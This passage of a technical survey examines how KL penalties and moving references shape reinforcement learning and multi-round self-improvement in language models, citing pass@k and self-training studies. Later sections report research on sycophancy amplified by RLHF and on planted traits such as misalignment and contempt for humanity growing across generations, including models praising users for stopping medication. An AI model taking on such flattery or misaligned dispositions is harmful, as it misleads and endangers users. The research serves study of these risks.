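By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its own base model at every number of attempts tested. The base model was therefore large enough to hold the extra ability, but it lacked a source of solutions that it rarely or never wrote itself.

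With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one response contained valid reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's coverage on these problems, although the sample was small.

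### Counting problems gained and lost

An overall pass@k score can hide changes in which problems a model solves. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions instead. In their main comparisons, they sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 responses per question from each model, depending on the benchmark. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

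The first two columns of figures show their counts, and the last two show them as shares of the questions each model could have gained or lost.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of unsolved questions gained | Share of solved questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
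| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the starting models had already solved most of them, so there were far more to lose. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained a larger share of the unsolved questions than they lost of the solved ones. The raw counts therefore make training look more one-sided than it was, although some of the unsolved questions may have been far too hard for the models to have a fair chance of solving them.

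Sampling also produces some gains and losses by chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 tries on average, and each gets 8,192 tries, exactly one of them will solve it nearly half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 163 losses against 36 gains.

NVIDIA trained the ProRL models with a KL penalty and reference resets, whereas Skywork removed the penalty for its released models. Both groups of models lost coverage overall. They started from different models and used different data, so the table can't isolate the penalty's effect, but it shows that training without a penalty doesn't guarantee wider coverage.

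Wu and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same dataset, then gave each version 256 attempts at each olympiad problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 49 problems that the initial model couldn't, but failed 25 that the initial model could solve. After DAPO, whose standard recipe has no KL penalty, it gained 25 and lost 61. This fits the sampling explanation, because supervised fine-tuning can teach solutions that the model wouldn't have produced itself.

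### NVIDIA's long run with a moving anchor

*Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's July 2025 report, makes a more hopeful case for reinforcement learning. Its model belongs to the same series as the ProRL models. The team trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using a penalty of β = 0.0001 and resetting the reference repeatedly. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

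The team reset the reference because the KL term could come to dominate the loss. A correct answer always earns the same reward, but the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference. Even at a very small β, updates may then pull the policy back toward the reference instead of improving its answers, as they did in Skywork's second stage.

The training record can't show how much the resets helped, because the team changed other things too. The second of the eight runs is the closest to a test, because it began with a reset and otherwise kept the first run's settings. Its validation scores continued to improve, whereas the coding score dropped sharply when the team extended the first run without a reset. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, which might have prevented the drop by itself. Separating the two effects would require a run that cleared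 the optimizer but kept the old reference.

Later runs added new data, a penalty for responses that never ended, more samples per problem and a longer context window. Any of these could have contributed to the final scores.

The 54.8-point gain on puzzles also overstates the improvement in reasoning, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags, even on simple arithmetic, and training fixed this. On some harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the team attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

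A large single-attempt gain also doesn't mean that a model can solve new problems. On a graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the ProRL model both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of questions and the ProRL model 30%. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts, so the long training run did expand what the model could solve on some tasks.

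### Whether the direction of the penalty matters

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blame the anchor's form for the lack of new solutions. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, and researchers call it reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = average of [log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x)], over responses y drawn from π_ref.

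Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to 50%. The reverse KL is about 6.2 nats, but the forward KL is only 0.7. If training instead cuts a common response from 50% to one in a million, the two values swap. A forward KL penalty therefore leaves more room for new solutions and better protects old ones.

Their method, RAPO, uses forward KL and adds a bonus for variety. It also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low, which weakens the pull toward the reference model's usual responses on problems it gets wrong. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and sampled 2,048 responses per problem from the AIME competitions. The table gives pass@1024 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

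| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with its usual penalty | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| RAPO without the flattened reference | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Full RAPO | 80.9% | 71.4% |

Full RAPO beat the base model on both tests, but the simpler version came last on one and first on the other. Each test has only about 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than 3 points.

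Deng and colleagues also looked at problems that the base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts. On these, full RAPO's pass@1024 was 35% for AIME 2024 and 48% for AIME 2025, compared with 25% and 17% for ordinary GRPO. The base model's overall scores imply at most six such problems in AIME 2024 and ten in AIME 2025. They chose the problems because the base model had failed them, so its score was zero by construction. A fresh set of base-model samples might have solved some too.

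Even if these gains are real, they don't show that reverse KL was the obstacle. Ordinary GRPO solved some of the same problems with its usual penalty, and Vojnovic and Yun showed that this penalty already acts like forward KL once training settles. RAPO also updates its reference during training, and the experiment had no version without a penalty. The proof that reverse KL blocks new solutions applies to responses that start with a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never assign.

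### Which losses of coverage are real

Apparent losses at large k can come from chance or from the way researchers run the test. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public models at the usual limits on response length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one showed a statistically supported lead at small k and loss at large k, and that result didn't survive a correction for testing several models. Many of the tests were too weak to rule out a small loss, however.

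The length limit matters because base models reach it more often. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of one base model's responses but only 12% of its trained counterpart's. With that limit, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 64. When the limit was 32,000 tokens, the base model overtook it, so the shorter limit had hidden a real loss from training.

Yang then tested four models at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, after removing overlap with one of the training sets. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL, fell about 2 points behind their base model by 128 attempts. Neither of the 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1, showed a statistically supported loss. AceReason-Nemotron solved 22 problems that its starting model had missed in 128 attempts, but missed 14 that the starting model had solved.

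The losses came from 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the base model had solved at least once and ProRL never solved. ProRL almost always finished its responses to these problems, and more than half of the responses gave the same wrong answer. On other hard problems, its success rate rose severalfold. Training made most rare solutions more common but led the model to settle on wrong answers to a few problems.

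Yang also tested whether the penalty's strength mattered. Four GRPO runs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model all fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems, the run with β = 0.001 trailed by 10 problems, and a matching run with β = 0.0001 trailed by 14. Weakening the penalty tenfold did not restore coverage, although differences this small could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning finished 24 problems ahead. None of the four GRPO runs removed the penalty entirely.

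*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Lost coverage may be largely avoidable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write responses, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this combination got 90.5% of the trained model's single-attempt gain. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Most of the single-attempt gain came from a few token choices, and keeping the base model's behaviour elsewhere preserved variety.

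The same experiment counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's most probable responses more likely. When Zhang and colleagues made those responses much more likely, the base model's AIME scores didn't consistently improve. The few choices the trained model made differently mattered, even though the base model could carry out most of the reasoning that followed.

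### Getting past the starting model

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model, the largest in this literature, from its pretrained state. They used β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps. The range of problems the model could solve, measured by pass@1024, grew early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

A fixed anchor can't explain the plateau, because the reference model kept changing. Tang and colleagues conclude that knowledge from pretraining sets "a rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach. The plateau is weak evidence for a bound that strict, since the test may have contained few further problems within the model's reach.

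In this project the penalty also made long training possible. When Tang and colleagues removed it from the training of a 104-billion-parameter version, the token probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software increasingly diverged, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, training stayed stable. For the trillion-parameter model, they later fine-tuned the original base model on the trained model's shortest correct solutions, then ran reinforcement learning without the penalty. This last stage raised the AIME 2026 score from 88.1% to 92.5%.

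Cai and colleagues offer the clearest 2026 evidence that a model can get well past its starting coverage, though their method relied on a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

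The method also changed which problems the models trained on, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a few dozen outside solutions addressed the sampling problem directly by giving GRPO correct responses to build on. Lowering β can't supply such responses, so a self-improvement loop without a teacher would have to find them through more sampling, hints or training on easier problems.

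## Experiments with self-improvement over several rounds

Each round of self-improvement builds on the model or data that the previous round produced, so an anchor could matter more than in a single training run. It could either stop errors from building up or hold back gains that would otherwise compound. In four studies from 2026, gains shrank or reversed within a dozen rounds, both with several kinds of anchor and without one, so the anchor is unlikely to be the main cause.

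### Chained training on code

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports the most dramatic collapse. Lin used REINFORCE to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming problems, rewarding only programs that passed every test. Training ran in "campaigns" of 50 steps, each starting from the model the previous one produced. The table gives the score at the start, peak and end of each campaign.

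| Campaign | No KL penalty | β = 0.05 | β rising from 0.01 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25, 1.00, 0.06 | 0.25, 1.00, 0.07 | 0.31, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Second | 0.63, 0.96, 0.75 | 0.56, 1.00, 0.10 | 0.63, 1.00, 0.06 |
| Third | 0.69, 1.00, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.94, 0.08 | 0.63, 1.00, 0.00 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the penalty neither lowered the peaks nor prevented the collapse, and the model without a penalty performed better at the end of the second and third campaigns. Lin concludes that the penalty did harm by keeping the model close to its degraded state from the end of the previous campaign.

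That explanation makes sense only if each campaign measured divergence from its own starting checkpoint. Lin never explicitly defines the reference model, but it seems to have changed with each campaign. A penalty toward the original model would have pulled a collapsed policy back toward working code, so the later campaigns don't test a fixed anchor. The reference was also the original model only in the first campaign, where the runs with no penalty and with β = 0.05 ended at 0.06 and 0.07.

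The scores are also very noisy. Each one is the share of 16 programs that passed on a single randomly chosen problem. If a model always solves a tenth of the problems, it has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one of them in 50 steps, so it can reach a peak of 1.00 without improving. A final score near zero may only mean that the last problem was hard. With β = 0.05, the first campaign ended at 0.07, but the second campaign, which started from that model, immediately scored 0.56. Lin doesn't say how many seeds were used for this table. If each column is a single chain, the gap between 0.75 and 0.10 at the end of the second campaign could come from the choice of problem.

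Another of Lin's tests raises the same doubt. In a single run of 200 steps, the score rose from 25% to 81% and then fell to nearly zero. Lin trained the checkpoints from steps 50, 100 and 150 for 20 more steps each. The step-50 checkpoint ended at 81% and the step-150 checkpoint at 0%, which Lin interprets as a collapsed model failing to recover. But the three checkpoints averaged 27%, 31% and 24% over those 20 steps.

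Lin ran the longer chains, of ten 20-step campaigns with no KL penalty, on three to five seeds each. Plain REINFORCE ended at 11.8% on average, while adding an early-stopping rule raised this to 22.2% and used about half the computing time. The rule carries forward the best checkpoint from each campaign instead of the last. It also ends each campaign three steps after the previous one's peak step, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 5% to 18% without the rule and 14% to 28% with it.

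Early stopping wasn't the only way to get this improvement. GRPO reached 20.7% without it. Adding early stopping to GRPO gave 17.0%, because one of the three chains fell to zero in its last campaign. REINFORCE reached 20.1% with a random search over learning rates and penalty strengths, so Lin's results don't rule out that a penalty can be useful.

It isn't clear how much ability the plain chains lost, either. After five campaigns, the trained models scored 12.3% on one set of held-out problems, about half the original model's 25.0%. On a different set they scored 41.5%, above the 34.2% of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training.

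### Restarting from the initial model

A developer can avoid carrying damaged weights forward by discarding the trained weights after every round and restarting from the original model. STaR does this, and so does ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2023. The main difference is that ReST-EM samples several solutions to each question and trains on every correct one.

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the two with their own method, HSIR, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first taught each Qwen model to reason at length by fine-tuning it on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model then wrote its own solutions to about 8,300 further questions. In every round, they trained the original base model on those 1,000 examples plus the newest correct solutions.

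The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after rounds one, two and three. For comparison, the last column shows the same base model's score after training once on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all the questions.

| Model | Before the loop | STaR | ReST-EM | HSIR | DeepSeek-R1's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.1 | 36.0, 37.8, 38.5 | 41.6, 42.8, 45.5 | 45.3, 46.5, 46.6 | 46.6 |
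| 3B | 49.0 | 49.3, 50.8, 47.8 | 55.2, 56.3, 56.5 | 55.7, 56.3, 57.6 | 58.7 |
| 7B | 62.5 | 61.2, 61.0, 61.6 | 64.2, 65.3, 65.3 | 67.3, 67.9, 68.7 | 74.0 |

Zhong and colleagues then extended the comparison to five rounds for the smallest model. STaR and ReST-EM improved and then declined, probably in the last two rounds, since both were still improving in round three. HSIR kept improving, but its gains tended to shrink. It added 7.2 points in the first round, 1.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third, where the gain amounts to a single test question.

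Zhong and colleagues suspect that the older methods overfitted to easy questions. With ten samples per question, ReST-EM gets about nine training examples from a question the model gets right 90% of the time, but only about one from a question it gets right 10% of the time. Even the 7-billion-parameter model left more than 500 questions without a correct solution.

HSIR corrects some of this imbalance by reusing failed solutions. It looks for a point where the model had stated the right answer before switching to a wrong one, cuts the text there, and has the model answer immediately. Nearly 70% of the questions with no correct solution in ten tries had at least one failed solution with such a point. HSIR also discards solutions with repetitive reasoning.

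The search for these points relies on the answer key, and the questions have only a few options, so some of the rescued solutions must be lucky guesses. Even so, adding the rescued solutions to ReST-EM's data raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.5% in a one-round test on the smallest model.

All three methods restarted from the same base model, so the restart alone can't explain why two of them declined while the third kept improving.

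### Keeping original data

These loops had a second anchor, because the 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions stayed in the training set in every round. STaR and ReST-EM still declined. Averaged over models and tasks, the DeepSeek-R1 solutions made up about a sixth of STaR's training examples and 2% of ReST-EM's. ReST-EM did better, but it also had about eight times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller share.

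In a separate one-round test, Zhong and colleagues increased the original data from 1,000 solutions to all 9,300. ReST-EM had raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 49.0% to 55.2% with the smaller set. With the full set, it raised the score from 58.7% to 61.8%, which was a higher final score but half the gain. The model had already trained on good solutions to the questions in the full set, so it probably had less to learn from its own.

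The source of the original data mattered too. Zhong and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter model 1,000 examples from four sources and ran one round of ReST-EM.

| Source of the original data | Before the loop | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 | 55.2 |
| QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| The model itself, shown three DeepSeek-R1 examples | 48.7 | 49.8 |
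| A fine-tuned 1.5B model | 42.5 | 47.2 |

When the original data came from the weakest source, the model's final score was lower than its starting score would have been with DeepSeek-R1's data. One round added 1.1 points when the model had written the data itself, compared with 6.2 points when the data came from DeepSeek-R1. Much of the improvement in this loop therefore seems to depend on help from a stronger model.

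However, poor original data can hurt both because it stays in the training set and because the first model learns from it before writing the rest of the data. These experiments can't separate the two effects. They measured accuracy and response length but not variety, so they don't show how well the retained data protected against model collapse.

### Iterative DPO with a moving reference

In DPO loops, each round often continues from the latest model and also uses it as the reference. Zhong and colleagues tested this with an existing method called IRPO, which pairs the model's correct solutions with its incorrect ones. On MedQA, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 62.5% to 64.3% in the first round, then fell to 63.2% in the second and 60.6% in the third, below its starting score. The smallest model improved in every round.

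When Zhong and colleagues used HSIR's data in the same kind of DPO loop, the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 70.5%. At all three model sizes, the DPO version finished 1.7 to 4.3 points above the version that restarted from the base model. Restarting may therefore have made the models somewhat less capable. But DPO also learns from incorrect solutions, which the restarted version discarded, so the anchor wasn't the only difference between the two.

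The moving reference did little to protect other skills. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's mathematics problems with IRPO and tested it on medical questions after each round. Its mathematics score stayed between 91% and 92%, but its medical score fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. With HSIR's better training data, the medical score stayed at about 53.5%.

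In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how errors in preference labels build up. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as a chat assistant for three rounds with β = 0.1. The first round used existing human preferences. In later rounds, the model wrote new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. Fu and Xue randomly flipped a fixed share of the preferences in every round.

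They compared two moving references. One was the latest model, and the other was a weighted average of the latest and earlier models, with the weights learned from preference data. The table shows how often a judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, preferred the trained model's responses to the initial model's after each round.

| Labels flipped | Latest model as reference | Averaged model as reference |
|---|---|---|
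| None | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

With clean labels and the latest model as reference, the win rate rose in every round, but with 10% of the labels flipped, it lost some of its gain in the third round. The average score from the reward model that had ranked the responses also fell, so the drop doesn't simply reflect a disagreement between judges.

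In the idealised theory, flipping 10% of labels at random shouldn't cause this reversal, because it only weakens the preference for better responses. More likely, training fitted some of the wrong labels, and the next round used the resulting model as its reference. When 70% of the labels were wrong, the average preference was reversed, and the damage grew every round.

An average of past models usually lies closer to the start of the loop than the latest model does. Anchoring to the average gave a better final result than anchoring to the latest model at every noise level. But distance from the start doesn't explain the whole benefit. With 10% of labels flipped, an equal-weight average reached 63.7%, compared with 68.4% for an average with learned weights. Learning the weights gave the method an extra chance to learn from the preference data.

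Fu and Xue didn't include a loop that kept the initial model as reference throughout. Ackermann and colleagues compared fixed and moving references more closely in their summarisation experiments, where resetting the reference changed DPO's win rate by less than two points. These win rates don't measure whether dispositions grew along with quality, which Roe and colleagues studied separately.

### A teacher that lags behind the student

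An average of past models can also supply the training target. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which a small Gemma 4 model, given only topic names, writes questions with worked solutions. A filter keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and after rewording the question. It also drops questions that the model being trained already answers consistently.

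Two versions of the model then take part in training. The student sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher sees the question and the worked solution, and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. After each step, the teacher's weights move a little toward the student's:

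new teacher = (1 − r) · old teacher + r · student,

where r is the update rate. After n steps, the initial weights still make up (1 − r)^n of the teacher. At r = 0.05 their share falls to 0.6% after 100 steps, while at r = 0.01 it is still 37%. The teacher is therefore a moving anchor, and r determines how far it lags.

Sick and colleagues tested four update rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

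| Update rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 |
| 1 (no lag) | 38.1 |
| 0.2 | 44.2 |
| 0.05 | 47.7 |
| 0.01 | 45.2 |

Without any lag, the loop gained almost nothing. Sick and colleagues explain that one noisy batch immediately changes the targets for the next, so errors can reinforce themselves. The table shows the teacher's scores, and averaging the weights also makes the final model slightly better. But at r = 0.05 the student alone scored 45.9%, so most of the benefit came from steadier training.

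The slowest teacher finished 2.5 points below the best one. Sick and colleagues think this teacher took up the student's improvements too slowly. If they are right, it delayed the gains rather than capping them, but confirming that would require a longer run with the slow teacher.

At the best update rate, accuracy rose to 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven, then fell to 46.2% after twelve and was the same after twenty. The standard deviation across three seeds was 0.8 points, so the drop is small but may be real. Accuracy didn't collapse, but a developer would still need labelled test questions to find the best round to stop at.

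As with IRPO, a moving anchor didn't reliably protect skills outside the training topics. After training on topics from MMLU and a common-sense test, the model's score on competition mathematics problems fell from 56.5% to 48.0%. When school mathematics replaced the common-sense topics in training, the score was 64.1%.

### Why the gains flatten

When answers can be checked, gains most likely level off because the model runs short of correct solutions that would teach it something new. When training relies on preferences, errors in the labels seem to matter more. Anchoring sometimes slowed progress over these rounds, but there is little evidence that it limited the total gains.

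Zhong and colleagues' results strongly suggest that restarting from the base model each round wasn't what limited ReST-EM's gains. On MedQA, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 74.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but only 65.3% after three rounds of ReST-EM. Both began from the same base model, so starting there didn't prevent a much higher score. On GSM8K, ReST-EM overtook the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions at all three sizes, despite restarting every round.

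A fixed KL penalty might be more restrictive. In theory, a second round adds nothing once the first round has reached the best trade-off against a fixed reference. But none of these loops seems to have kept a KL penalty toward the initial model after the first round, so they don't test that prediction.

The evidence for a shortage of useful data is more direct. ReST-EM's training set grew by only a fifth between the first and third rounds, from 44,700 to 53,600 examples on average, and most of the examples came from easy questions. HSIR added solutions to harder questions and kept improving for longer. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat ReST-EM by 8.7 points, which shows that the largest model could have learned more from the medical questions if it had found better solutions.

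Sick and colleagues' model wrote a new set of questions every round, yet its gains stopped after seven rounds, so new questions alone aren't enough to keep a model improving. Doubling the number of questions per round from 285 to 570 lowered the final score slightly, from 47.7% to 46.9%. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only amplify what the model already knows.

A weak judge reduces gains more with some methods than with others. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the answer key with the model's own majority vote, ReST-EM's average gain after one round fell only from 4.7 to 3.9 points. The drop was much larger for the 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA, from 6.2 to 2.7 points.

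Sick and colleagues turned off their filters and replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones. Their method lost only 1.9 points, while fine-tuning directly on the same data lost 5.7. Their method lost less because the teacher model receives the answer as a hint, and its output depends only partly on that hint. A closely related method that used human-written questions and reference solutions reached 49.6% on MMLU, only about two points above the loop in which the model judged its own output.

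Label errors did more damage in Fu and Xue's preference loop. When the latest model was the reference, flipping a tenth of the labels lowered the score by 1.4 points after the first round and 4.2 after the third. With the averaged reference, it lowered the third-round score by 2.4 points. In that loop, an anchor closer to earlier models preserved more of the gains when the judge was weak.

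## How much behavioural drift an anchor prevents for the capability it costs

In several experiments, a KL penalty prevented most of an unwanted change in behaviour with little loss of the skill the researchers wanted. The loss was much larger when the skill was unfamiliar to the initial model. The penalty applies equally to wanted and unwanted changes, so the result depends on how strongly training favours each.

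### The price of a skill and of a bad habit

As Ono and colleagues put it, a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

It therefore prices a skill and a bad habit by the same formula. Suppose each response to a prompt either has some property or lacks it. Moving the property's rate from p to q takes at least

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats.

This is the full KL divergence if the policy keeps the original proportions within each group of responses. Any change to those proportions adds to it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the matching split for forward KL, with one term for the change in the share of correct responses, one for changes among the correct responses, and one for changes among the incorrect responses.

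| Change | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Success on a problem, from 1% to 90% | 3.8 nats |
| Bad behaviour, from 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 nats |
| Bad behaviour, from 0.1% to 65% | 3.8 nats |

The skill requires about 270 times as much KL divergence as the tenfold rise in bad behaviour. A KL limit loose enough to allow the skill would easily allow that rise too, and could even allow the behaviour in most responses. Monitoring the total divergence wouldn't help much either, because an extra 0.014 nats is easy to miss beside 3.8. Yet over a million conversations, that increase means 10,000 bad responses instead of 1,000.

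Training also usually measures KL divergence only on its own prompts. If training uses mathematics problems and the bad behaviour appears in conversations about health, the penalty doesn't measure that behaviour and can restrain it only indirectly, by limiting changes to weights that both kinds of response share.

### Drift needs a push as well as room

A large budget doesn't make a behaviour grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under the best anchored policy, a behaviour becomes more common only if it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the initial model's responses. When the penalty is strong relative to the differences in reward, the change in the behaviour's rate is roughly

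p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β,

where p is the initial rate and the reward gap is the average reward of responses that show the behaviour minus the average for those that don't.

This considerably changes the comparison in nats. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty coefficient of about 0.147, training raises the skill's success rate from 1% to 90%. Under the same penalty, a bad behaviour that earns an extra 0.01 rises only from 0.1% to 0.107%. To reach 1%, it would have to earn an extra 0.34, about a third of the reward for a correct answer. The penalty allows enough drift for the bad behaviour to become more common, but a small reward for it has little effect. Resetting the reference removes much of this protection, because the effect of the small reward then compounds.

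Loosening an anchor can also reverse the direction of drift. Suppose honest replies always get a reward of 0.3, while flattering replies get 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Flattery gets less reward on average, so under a tight anchor (β = 1) the best policy reduces the share of flattering replies from 5% to 4.4%. Under a looser anchor (β = 0.1), the few flattering replies with a reward of 1 get enough extra weight to raise that share to 85%. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. A test under a tight anchor may therefore not predict what happens under a loose one.

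Training on a checkable reward may not push a model toward unsafe behaviour at all. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that the best anchored policy is exactly as safe as the initial model if safety and success are statistically independent in the initial model's responses. They also tested Qwen models on five sets of harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and found that safety held steady or improved. Their ablations varied the algorithm, model size and task, but not the anchoring penalty, so the results don't show how much the anchor contributed.

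Independence is a strong assumption, and the loss of truthfulness in CARE-RFT shows that mathematics training without a penalty can damage unrelated behaviour. One reason is that prompts share weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this effect in a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answer made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. An ideal anchored policy would keep that share at every β, because both answers earn the same reward.

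In actual training without a penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, because training on all the other problems taught the model to avoid that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Rewards for other prompts can therefore affect whether a bad habit grows.

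### Planted traits over repeated rounds

Roe and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether dispositions grow in a loop. They started with a model that had a planted trait and trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. The seven traits they tested were sycophancy, misalignment (such as reckless financial advice), contempt for humanity, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, mystical "bliss" and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100 on twelve questions. They counted a run as amplification if the score in cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points higher than the seeded model's.

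The experiments used three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on chat responses, fine-tuning on free-form documents to imitate pretraining on web text that earlier models wrote, and DPO. In the main versions of the first two, every cycle restarted from the initial model, so only the data carried the trait forward.

Amplification was rare with the first two methods. It occurred in 12 of 270 trials with documents: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. With chat responses, the superstitious trait grew when seeded with 24 examples but died out when seeded with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the chat runs that had shown amplification. It recurred in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained the seeded model too.

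Restarting probably wasn't the main reason for this stability. Roe and colleagues still found no significant amplification when each cycle of document training continued from the last model instead. In chat training, hopelessness amplified in 16 of 30 repeats with continual training and in 20 of 30 with restarts. Copying a predecessor's outputs does little to strengthen or weaken a trait, so an anchor had little drift to prevent.

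The DPO experiment did train the model to favour its newer behaviour. In every cycle after the first, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer model. When each cycle continued from the previous one, the bliss and superstition traits grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

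Each cycle's starting model also served as its reference, so the restarted runs had both fresh weights and a fixed reference, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The initial model also lacked the planted trait, so every restart worked against that trait.

Changing β alone did much less. Roe and colleagues tried values from 0.025 to 0.4 in the continual runs. Superstition grew at every value when each cycle used at least 80 response pairs. A larger β affected how much it grew, and responses lost coherence in only three runs, all with β at 0.05 or below. Each cycle lasted just 20 to 80 updates, so the policy had little time to move far enough from its latest reference to meet much resistance.

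Amplified models often produced broken text, but not reliably enough for a developer to count on it as a warning. In chat and document training, many models became repetitive, and one replied almost entirely in emojis. But some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication, and the models from continual DPO mostly stayed coherent too.

On this evidence, restarting looks like an effective safeguard. But Roe and colleagues scored coherence and didn't test mathematics, coding or knowledge, so their study doesn't show how much capability the restarted models lost.

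### An anchor also preserves bad dispositions

An anchor holds a model near its starting dispositions, whether good or bad. If the initial model flatters users, the anchor's penalty makes the flattery harder to train out.

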